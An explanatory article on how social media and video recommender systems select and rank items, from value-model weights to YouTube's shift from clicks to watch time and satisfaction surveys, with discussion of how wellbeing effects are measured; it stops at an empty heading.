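# How recommendation algorithms order what people watch and read, and what this does to their wellbeing

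## How a feed chooses the next item, and how its effects are measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger stock, such as videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify, or mostly posts on Facebook and X. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media platforms made such systems central only in the 2010s. Until then, many platforms relied on a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) gives this history and explains that platforms made the change because people follow more than they have time to read. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

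Critics blame these systems for low mood, poor attention and compulsive use. These claims are hard to test because users experience several possible causes at once. Someone who feels worse after an hour of short videos may have been affected by the ranking (which videos were shown), the format (short clips, often with autoplay, which starts the next item without any action by the user), spending the hour on the platform instead of on something else, or a combination of these. Evidence about autoplay therefore can't be used to measure the effect of ranking, and neither kind of evidence settles whether people would be better off without the platform.

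### From a large stock to a short list

Platforms hold too many videos to run an elaborate prediction on each one every time someone opens the app, so they narrow the choice in stages, starting with quick, rough methods. Edelson and colleagues compare five social media platforms in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute and describe much the same process at each, in which the software selects candidates, ranks them and assembles a feed. Candidates come from accounts the user follows, items that friends have liked or commented on, and strangers whose material resembles what the user has watched. On X, only half the candidates for the main feed come from sources the user has opted to see. X's software removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts before it scores anything, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press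 account of the code.

*UniRec* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with more than 100 million daily users. In the company's logs from early 2024, a single request starts with 8,000 candidate videos, and successive stages reduce them to 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6. Only videos that pass the early stages get a careful prediction.

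For each remaining candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to like it or comment on it, and how many seconds they would watch. It bases these estimates on how similar people responded to similar items. One common method represents every user and item as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where closer points are more alike. The data is mostly behavioural because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to over half a million videos.

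Even so, the predictions are poor for any single item. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over five in a hundred on TikTok. The systems are better at finding what will appeal to many people or to a particular niche.

### The ranking score

At this point every candidate carries several predictions on different scales, and the feed needs a single order. The usual solution is a ranking score, the number by which the software sorts items:

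score = sum of (weight × predicted response)

Engineers call this formula a value model or value function. *SilverTorch* (2025), which describes a large recommender running on graphics processors, presents the weights as the importance of each user action to business objectives. X describes the final score in its For You feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Production formulas are still weighted sums at their core, but they are more complicated than the one above. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, notes that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

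The three videos in this example are invented. The first score column weights a like at 1, a comment at 1 and each second of viewing at 0.01.

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected seconds | Score at first | Comment weight raised to 10 | Predicted satisfaction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.40 | **1.20** |
| B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.25 | **0.79** | 0.99 |
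| C | 0.06 | 0.01 | 40 | **0.47** | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Video C has the highest score at first, with 0.06 + 0.01 + (0.01 × 40) = 0.47. Viewing time contributes 0.40 of that, despite its small weight, because the weight is multiplied by 40 seconds. A list of weights is therefore of little use without the size of the quantities they multiply.

Raising the comment weight from 1 to 10 lifts the score of video B, which people are six times as likely to comment on, to 0.79 and moves it into first place. B overtakes C once the comment weight passes 5.4. B may draw comments because it contains a good question or because it provokes arguments, and the formula has no term to distinguish the two.

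Finally, suppose the system also predicts how satisfied the viewer would be on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. With a weight of 1 on that prediction, A ranks first with a score of 1.20. The videos and the viewer's likely behaviour have stayed the same throughout, so which video ranks first depends on the weights.

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) argue that a platform should give a behaviour more weight if it shows that the user values the item, and less if creators can easily game it or the model predicts it badly. Platforms often want to know which weights keep users coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate this. Experiments can test only a small share of the possible combinations of weights, and in past data the effect of the weights is hard to separate from differences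 between users.

A weight can also reward something nobody intended. At Kuaishou, long videos tend to collect more watch time because they are long. When Kong and colleagues trained two stages of the system together without correcting for this, videos of five minutes or more gained 25.0% in the final ranking relative to the baseline. With a correction that compared videos only with others of similar length, the gain was 3.2%.

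The satisfaction term also has a weakness, because its value of 0.8 for video A is a guess. Platforms such as YouTube survey a small sample of viewers and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions may still improve a feed across millions of users, but they are a weak guide to what one person will think of one video.

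### Variety, repetition and order

Sorting by score alone makes a feed monotonous. If a user often responds to one creator, everything from that creator scores well and fills the top of the list. So the last step is reranking, which changes the order of the items the platform has already selected.

In the first set of scores, C leads with 0.47, followed by A with 0.31 and B with 0.25. If C and A come from the same creator, and the software halves the score of any second item from a creator already in the list, A falls to about 0.16 and B moves up to second place. X also lowers scores for repeated appearances by one account. *AgenticRecTune* (2026), which automates the tuning of such settings, describes the reranking stage as the place to add topic diversity and limit content fatigue. In a live test at that stage, its settings raised a diversity measure by 3.43% and also raised both engagement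 measures, so more variety does not have to reduce engagement.

Sequencing means deciding the order in which selected items appear, including how each depends on those before it. The items with the highest individual scores do not always make the best list, since a user may stop before reaching the fifth item. *SurvEval* (2026) therefore scores whole lists, combining an estimate of how far the user will browse with the value of each item along the way. Value there still means expected engagement, and a more sophisticated ordering method does not settle what goal the order should serve.

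### Learning from its own output

The system adds the user's responses to its training data and uses them to make its next predictions. These data are biased because the system's earlier rankings determined which items the user saw and in what order. People pay more attention to items near the top of a feed, so a like on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a like on the tenth, and engineers have to separate the effect of position from the effect of interest. The data also contain no responses to the thousands of videos that the user never saw.

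When a user lingers on two videos about a break-up, the feed can respond with more of them, and each gives the user another chance to linger. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that grows more concentrated on one theme as the user responds to it, and it can form even if the user doesn't enjoy the theme. Because the recommender learns from what people watch, an intervention that changes their viewing, such as a bedtime reminder, can also retrain the recommender.

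How strongly a feed responds to a user depends on the platform and the action. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues ran controlled experiments on the home feeds of YouTube, Reddit and X in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (2024). On YouTube, liking videos and simply watching them changed the recommended topics most. Reddit's feed depended almost entirely on which communities a user had joined. X's feed responded less to every action, though following an account had the most noticeable effect.

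A system that showed only its current best guess would also stop learning about other items. Suppose a platform has shown one video 10,000 times, with likes from 6% of viewers, and a new one 20 times, with a single like, or 5%. If the platform sorts by those rates, the new video ranks lower and may never appear again. But one like in twenty is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 20%. Exploration means showing such uncertain items to learn how viewers respond, even though this loses some engagement now. Exploitation means sticking to interests the system has already identified. Habib and colleagues found that YouTube leaned more towards exploitation than X or Reddit did.

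### Testing a change

Platforms evaluate changes to a feed with A/B tests. They randomly assign users to two groups, give one the new version and the other the old, and compare what the groups do. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change.

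Kuaishou tested its new ranking system on 5% of live traffic for nine weeks. In the final week, total watch time was 0.675% higher than under the old system, time in the app was 0.616% higher, and the number of active users was 0.189% higher. Kong and colleagues report ten measures, all of which improved, and conclude that the gains did not come from trading one objective against another. That is true of these ten measures, but they all record exposure or behaviour and none is a survey answer, so the test could not have detected a change in how people felt about what they watched.

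Nine weeks is long by industry standards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. Teams may also keep a holdout, a random group that goes without the new features for six to twelve months. Short and long tests can give different results. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula, leaving out some that lower clickbait's ranking. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. This is why, in *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute asks platforms to continuously run holdouts of twelve months or more and to publish the results, along with the weights in their value models.

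A holdout misses some effects no matter how long it runs. The method relies on one person's assignment not affecting another person's experience, but creators adapt to what a ranking rewards, and people in both groups see what they make.

The word "maximise" is also ambiguous here. Saying that a platform maximises watch time can mean that its ranking score includes a watch-time term, that it rejects any feature that lowers watch time in a two-week test, or that its executives have made hours of viewing a company goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these three practices, and a platform can follow any one of them without the others.

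### Engagement, satisfaction, mood and wellbeing

Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Platforms use it because they can measure it immediately and link it to a particular item. A company may care whether people still use the service next year, but no one can trace that back to a single post. Engagement is a proxy for such aims, but it is ambiguous because people comment both on things that delight them and on things that make them furious.

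Satisfaction is a user's own judgement of an item or a session, usually collected through a survey question. It is one form of stated preference, which is what users say they want to see, as opposed to what they click or watch. Some surveys ask about a single post ("Is this post worth your time?"), others about the platform as a whole. A survey of a random sample represents users more evenly than engagement data, in which a small fraction of heavy users often accounts for most of the activity. Workshop participants said that asking whether a post makes you angry can give a very different result from asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

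Momentary mood is how a person feels now or felt very recently. The standard way to measure it is experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel and what they have been doing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used this method with Twitter users and found lower short-term wellbeing when people used the site. This result is a correlation, and people may open the app because they already feel bored or low.

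Subjective wellbeing covers people's reports of their life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety or low mood over a longer period. In a typical question, Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. Other questionnaires add up answers about symptoms of depression or anxiety over the past two weeks. Work, health, money and family all affect these answers, so the effect of changing the order of posts can be hard to detect.

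The measures can easily give different results. Someone may watch for longer, rate each video highly, feel flat after putting the phone down and report the same life satisfaction as a month earlier.

### How to read an effect size

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how much an outcome typically varies between people, and an effect in SDs is the effect divided by that amount. If life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale has an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is 0.1 points, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An effect of 0.2 SD is 0.4 points and would move the same person to about the 58th.

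Cunningham and colleagues estimate that changing the ranking typically shifts broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

Effects this small are hard to tell from chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and an estimate of 0.05 SD, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, which is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a moderate benefit. With 10,000 in each group, it narrows to between 0.02 and 0.08. Researchers need roughly 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 SD if they don't adjust for people's earlier answers. Many academic experiments are smaller than that. When one of them reports "no significant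 effect", the width of the interval shows whether the experiment ruled out a meaningful change or was too imprecise to do so.

An average can also hide large differences between people. A mean gain of a tenth of a point might mean that everyone gained that much, or that one person in twenty gained two points and the rest gained nothing. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder, and a study of the general population could easily miss that harm.

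People in experiments do not always follow instructions. If 1,000 people agree to leave a platform for a month and only 600 do, comparing those 600 with the people who stayed would be misleading, because those who found it easy to leave probably already differed from the rest. An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions. If leaving improves wellbeing by 0.10 SD in the 600 and does nothing for the other 400, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.06 SD. This is a fair estimate of the effect of being asked to leave, but it underestimates the effect of leaving on those who do.

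Some good experiments don't follow the rule strictly. Stray and colleagues changed people's feeds through a browser extension that 17,095 people installed, but they analyzed only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups, which greatly reduces the concern that it biased the comparison, but their result still describes people willing to keep the extension.

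### What an experiment compares

Comparing one ranking with another is the most direct test of how ranking affects people. Both groups use the same app, with the same buttons and autoplay, and only the choice or order of items differs. Participants often cannot tell which version they have, so their expectations are less likely to affect their answers. A null result means that the alternative did no better or worse than the platform's usual ranking, which could be because both are harmless or because both do the same harm.

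Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures more than the effect of ranking. People given the chronological feed lose posts from strangers as well as the ordering by algorithm. They also tend to spend less time on the platform, which could itself change their mood. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in the platforms' own long-running tests, the "chronological" feed usually keeps some quality filters and diversity rules, while the ranked feed depends on much besides predicted engagement.

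Comparing people who use a platform with people who leave it can't show how much of a rise in wellbeing, if any, is due to ranking, because leaving also changes the format, messages from friends, the news people see, and how they spend their time. Participants also know which group they are in, so someone who expects to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better. To measure the effect of autoplay or the short-video format, researchers have to change only that feature and keep the ranking the same.

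## YouTube: from counting clicks to predicting satisfaction

YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 company post by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube. At first the system ranked videos by popularity and gave everyone the same "Trending" page, which not many people watched. YouTube later moved from counting clicks to measuring watch time, and then to predicting how viewers would rate what they watched. By 2021, recommendations produced more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions did.

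### From clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube filled the homepage and the column beside the player with videos that attracted clicks. People click before they have seen a video, so a click mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Because the system counted every click as a success, a misleading thumbnail could lead YouTube to recommend a video more, even if most viewers left within seconds. Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a 2011 Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds only fans talking about it.

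YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced in 2012 that time watched would become the leading signal, though clicks would still count. In another post, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. A two-minute video could therefore rank above an hour-long one if people tended to keep watching afterwards. The company warned creators that making videos artificially long or short might backfire.

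Goodrow reports that views fell by 20% immediately. Some fall makes sense, because a viewer who finds the Wimbledon footage on the first try produces one view instead of five. Watch time rose at once, and Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube also reported higher long-run retention, meaning more people kept using the site. YouTube published no breakdown of the lost views, so it's unclear how many came from clicks that disappointed viewers and how many came from short videos that people had enjoyed.

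When YouTube explained its move to watch time, it treated more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also had commercial reasons. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and more viewing meant more revenue for YouTube's partners. Ranking by watch time removes the reward for a thumbnail that gets people to click on a video they soon abandon. But watch time doesn't distinguish an absorbed viewer from one who is too tired to stop, and autoplay can add minutes that the viewer didn't choose. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

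Current watch time can be a poor predictor even of future watch time. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A team relying on a two-week test of watch time would probably have rejected the change.

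### The rankers of 2016 and 2019

Two Google papers describe how YouTube implemented these aims in software. Both are now dated, but they show what the change of metric meant in practice.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a system with two neural networks. One selected candidate videos from YouTube's stock, and the other ranked them. The ranking network's target was expected watch time per impression (*Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, 2017). Each time YouTube shows someone a recommended video is one impression, whether or not they click on it. This target was narrower than the length of a whole session.

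A blog post on the paper *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) outlines how the engineers used weighted logistic regression to predict watch time. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without one. The weighted version counts each click in proportion to how long the person then watched.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers who click watch for half a minute on average. The second gets 50 clicks, and its viewers watch for four minutes on average. The misleading video ranks first by click rate, 10% to 5%. If each click is weighted by its watch time, the misleading video's odds are 50 minutes divided by 900 unclicked impressions, or about 0.06. The second video's odds are 200 divided by 950, or about 0.21,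 so it now ranks first, with odds almost four times as high. These odds are close to the true averages of 0.05 and 0.20 minutes per impression because clicks are rare.

The later paper, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that predicts several kinds of response instead of one. It groups them into engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes. A video that keeps people watching may get few likes, and a network that predicts both may do each badly. The engineers therefore used a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks that all the predictions share. A separate gate for each prediction sets how much it draws on each expert, so predictions of likes and viewing can share some patterns without relying on all the same ones.

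The 2019 ranker also corrected for the extra attention that items near the top receive. If 6% of viewers would click a video in first place and 2% would click it in tenth, a model that ignores position will rate the video three times as attractive if its data come from first place rather than tenth. It will then keep a video that happened to be shown first at the top, and collect more inflated data.

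Kumthekar and colleagues added a small side network, or shallow tower, to estimate how much of each response was due to the video's position. The main network then had to account only for the rest, so the software could rank videos without the position effect. Slashdot's *YouTube is Experimenting With Ways To Make Its Algorithm Even More Addictive*, which quotes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that engagement rose significantly when the researchers tested their changes on the live site. The correction improved the system's estimate of what people would click on, but did not address whether clicks were the right thing to predict.

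### Predicting ratings from a few surveys

To address the weakness of watch time, YouTube introduced what it calls valued watchtime, the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. It asks some viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars, and counts only videos that get four or five. YouTube trains a model on some of these ratings to predict everyone else's, and checks the model's predictions against the rest.

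In an invented example, a viewer would finish either a 12-minute video or a 6-minute one. The 12-minute video ranks higher by watch time. But if the model predicts a 30% chance that the viewer would give it four or five stars, its expected valued watchtime is 3.6 minutes. The 6-minute video, with an 80% chance, has an expected 4.8 minutes and would rank higher. YouTube doesn't publish how it combines predicted ratings with its other signals, and Goodrow writes that there is no set formula. For example, if someone shares nearly everything, including videos they rate at one or two stars, the system gives that person's shares less weight.

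The method depends on very few answers. YouTube doesn't give its response rate, but *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's app shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. That comes to fewer than 100 answers per million views. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same prediction model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

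People who answer the surveys also differ from those who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 Google paper, found that groups with higher response rates also gave higher ratings. Suppose 1,000 people watch music videos and 80% are satisfied, while another 1,000 watch news and 50% are satisfied. If 4% of the music viewers and 1% of the news viewers answer, 32 of the 40 answers from music viewers and 5 of the 10 from news viewers will be satisfied. That makes 74% of the answers satisfied, compared with 65% of all the viewers.

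The paper's remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the estimated chance of getting it. Each music answer then counts for 25 viewers and each news answer for 100, which brings the estimate back to 65%. This corrects only for differences in response rates that the platform can predict. If satisfied news viewers are more likely to answer than dissatisfied ones who look the same in the data, that bias remains.

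The rating scale is also a problem because people rarely choose anything below four, so "valued" watchtime can end up close to ordinary watch time. YouTube seems to have known about this. In 2018 it tried a survey with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to separate a decent video from an excellent one.

The timing of surveys is a harder problem, because YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals, and a star rating is a reaction to one video. Someone might give five stars to each of twelve videos and still regret the evening. Some platforms ask about the last session when the person next opens the app, which gives them time to reconsider. YouTube has also asked people to rate their experience that day, and in 2023 it asked whether the homepage had shown them too much clickbait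 or too few new topics. Answers about a whole session are harder to use in ranking because they don't show which video caused the dissatisfaction.

Viewers can also be satisfied with a video that misinforms them. Goodrow's example is someone who reports being very satisfied with claims that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore judges quality on viewers' behalf, overriding predicted satisfaction with separate scores trained on human evaluators' assessments. When it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, the time US viewers spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

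### Video length in YouTube Shorts

People swipe through Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos, without choosing thumbnails, so the system depends heavily on how long they stay on each video. But 20 seconds of watching means something different for a 20-second video than for a three-minute one. Video length can therefore distort the ranking, a problem called duration bias. Ranking by seconds watched favours long videos, as Kuaishou found when it trained its ranking stages together, while ranking by the share of the video watched favours short ones, because they are easier to finish.

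Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a September paper from Google, try to remove it by splitting each prediction in two. A baseline model sees only the length of the video, the user's general habits and the context of the session. It predicts what would usually happen in those circumstances. A second model sees everything, including how well the video suits the user, and the two add up as follows:

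predicted response = baseline + advantage

Both terms are in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The baseline trains separately, which encourages the second model to learn only what the baseline can't explain.

A viewer might usually finish 70% of 15-second videos and 25% of one-minute videos. Suppose the model predicts a 75% chance that they will finish a particular 15-second clip and a 50% chance for a particular one-minute video. The clip has the higher raw prediction, but it exceeds the viewer's usual rate by only 0.25 in log-odds, compared with 1.10 for the longer video, so the longer video's prediction is the better sign of interest.

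The second model represents its "latent value" with three numbers: how much the person is likely to watch, how actively they will respond, and whether that response will be positive or negative. Its training signals include likes, dislikes and survey answers. The ranking score leaves out the activity number because people respond actively to things they hate as well as things they love.

On past data, the model predicted watch time, likes and dislikes better than the existing system, but was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. The drop in accuracy came from videos under a minute. Chang and colleagues argue that the old system did well on these because it had learned that short videos get finished, and that the new model's results reflect genuine preference. They may be right, but lower accuracy on short videos doesn't show that. Another limitation is that if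 people do enjoy longer videos more on average, the baseline absorbs that preference along with the bias.

In a 14-day A/B test on Shorts, the new model raised a "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. The paper never defines this metric, which could be a survey score, a count of likes, a prediction from another model or some mixture. If it includes the same responses that the model was trained on, part of the gain may come from predicting those responses better. The paper also reports "neutral guardrail metrics" without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether people watched more or less. The result is good evidence that the system improved by a standard YouTube cares about, but it isn't yet evidence that viewers enjoyed themselves 2.67% more, and the paper reports no results on mood or wellbeing.

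### Training on "Are you satisfied with this video?"

The Kuaishou study, from January 2026, is much clearer about what it measured. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen once the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The viewer can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain without leaving the video. Li and colleagues designed the question to capture an immediate reaction, so it can't record later regret.

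There are so few answers that they would have little effect in ordinary training, alongside billions of clicks and seconds watched. Li and colleagues therefore gave them a separate set of parameters, which learns from pairs of videos where one received a better answer than the other. Errors in this part of the model don't alter the main network. A further training step compares the main ranking with the satisfaction model on such pairs and nudges the ranking towards the video that people preferred. This step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human choices. The main network still produces the final ranking.

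Kuaishou tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two parts of its service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.929% in one and 0.531% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Watch time also rose, by 0.563% and 0.456%. The gains in satisfaction are small, but they are easier to interpret than a larger gain on an undefined metric because they are based on answers to a specific question.

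The test has its own weaknesses. The system was trained and evaluated with the same survey, and seven days is too short to show whether people stay satisfied. Because satisfaction and watch time rose together, the test also doesn't show what Kuaishou would do with a change that made people happier but kept them on the app for less time. Li and colleagues validate the questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also watch and interact more than usual. This is only partly reassuring, because the survey is most useful where its results differ from what behaviour suggests.

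### What other companies learned

Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop where five of the seven platforms were already predicting survey answers about individual posts or videos. Several reported finding at least one survey whose predictions were associated with higher long-term retention, though not every wording worked and no clear public evidence supports the claim. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used a "worth your time" survey to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

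Quality scores were another common addition. These rate an item regardless of who sees it, for example as clickbait or as trustworthy news. Many participants had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, most strongly for politics and health. Participants generally believed that giving quality more weight reduces engagement somewhat at first but improves retention later, as YouTube saw with tabloid videos. A company willing to wait can therefore have a business reason to rank by something other than immediate engagement.

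It is much harder to change how people feel about a platform or about their lives. Two companies used surveys of overall satisfaction to judge new features, and most ranking changes moved the answers too little to detect. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For instance, a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but raising their general wellbeing is difficult. Similarly, in an internal Instagram study, hiding like counts, which changes the display and not the ranking, cut reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

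Companies also used feedback about what people didn't want to see. Facebook trained a model on users' clicks on the small X that dismisses a post, and used the model's predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8–10%. But on most platforms, only a few percent of users use such controls, other than following accounts. One company increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

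### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment, in which volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of five groups, which determined what the button did. In four groups it sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. In the control group it sent nothing. The button looked the same in every group, so people's expectations should have been similar.

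The analysis covered 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. A model trained on their decisions estimated the rest. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented, relative to the control group:

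| Button | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Bad recommendations were uncommon even in the control group, where they made up about 2.3% of all pairs. At that rate, someone who sees 200 recommendations a day would get between four and five that resembled a given rejected video. If the percentages in the table hold for all recommendations, pressing "not interested" would reduce that to about four, and "don't recommend channel" to between two and three. Recommendations from the rejected channel still appeared after people pressed the channel button, though they fell from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%.

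YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Mezha.Media reports that she also criticised how Mozilla defined similar videos. The objection is partly fair, because a person who rejects one horror video may still want others, and Mozilla itself acknowledges that one press shouldn't necessarily suppress a whole topic. But if "not interested" applies to little beyond a single video, many users will misunderstand it. Tubefilter (2022) adds that the volunteers may not represent YouTube's users, and that Mozilla competes with Google's browser. Unrepresentative volunteers don't bias the comparison between buttons, because the buttons were assigned at random, but the size of the effects could differ among ordinary users.

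A separate test in August 2022, reported in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), used automated accounts and got a very different number. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then tried one method of removing the topic, repeating it 40 times. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, and "don't recommend channel" removed 49%. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla had also found that the buttons worked less well there than on the homepage.

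Persistence probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts tried 40 times to remove a single topic and did nothing else. Mozilla's participants who used the button rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and went on using YouTube as usual. Since watching is a strong signal, a person who rejects a topic and later watches another video about it gives the system conflicting evidence. In the automated test, "don't recommend channel" was less effective because it removed nearly all videos from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic took their place. With only five accounts for each combination of topic and method, the exact percentages are uncertain.

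Few people are likely to press a button 40 times, and many don't know it exists. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44% were unaware of "not interested". Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. Convenience also matters. In Mozilla's experiment, people with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those with only YouTube's own menus. Feedback varied too much for that difference to be statistically significant, but the difference was clear when Mozilla left out the heaviest users, at 50 times compared with 23. Adding the button did not significantly change how much people watched.

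## Netflix and Spotify: autoplay, playlists and the order of items

YouTube's published rankers mostly score videos one at a time, but how much someone enjoys a video or song also depends on what came just before it. A third comedy clip in a row may be less funny than the first, an effect psychologists call satiation. Contrast also affects enjoyment, so a slow song can be a relief after three loud ones but dull after three slow ones. Both effects can make people prefer a varied sequence even if they like one kind of item best.

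### Why the top three items may not make the best sequence

In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) model satiation by assuming that an item's value falls each consecutive time a person gets it and climbs back towards its original level during a break.

In this invented example, a viewer has time for three clips. The system has three comedy clips, which the viewer would rate 10, 9 and 8 if they hadn't just watched another comedy clip, and a cooking clip they would rate 7. A comedy clip's rating drops by 3 points for each comedy clip watched in a row just before it, and watching one clip of another kind restores the full rating.

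| Sequence | Value of each clip when watched | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy (10), comedy (9), comedy (8) | 10 + 6 + 2 | 18 |
| Comedy (10), comedy (9), cooking (7) | 10 + 6 + 7 | 23 |
| Comedy (10), cooking (7), comedy (9) | 10 + 7 + 9 | **26** |

Sorting by score produces three comedy clips and the lowest total. Replacing the last comedy clip with the cooking clip adds 5 points, even though the cooking clip has the lowest score of the four. Moving the cooking clip to the middle adds another 3 points without changing which clips are shown.

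Software could find the best sequence here by updating the values after each clip and always choosing the highest. Leqi and colleagues prove that this works when every kind of item loses and regains its appeal in the same predictable way. If some kinds regain it more slowly than others, the system has to plan ahead, after first estimating how quickly people tire of each kind. Platforms deal with the same problem much more crudely, by applying fixed penalties to repeated creators.

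Planning ahead is difficult because there are so many possible sequences. There are 970,200 ways to fill just three slots from 100 songs. Researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices lead to the highest total reward over a series of steps. The software values each song by the listener's immediate response plus the predicted responses later in the session.

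*DJ-MC* (2014) describes an early playlist system that learned both which songs a listener liked and which transitions between songs they liked. It started with no knowledge of the listener, adapted within a session of 25 to 50 songs, and did better than a method that considered only the individual songs. Tomasi, Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify trained playlist software on simulated listeners, so it could try many playlists without playing the bad ones to real people (*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In live tests, the software improved what they call user-satisfaction metrics.

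### Do people notice the order?

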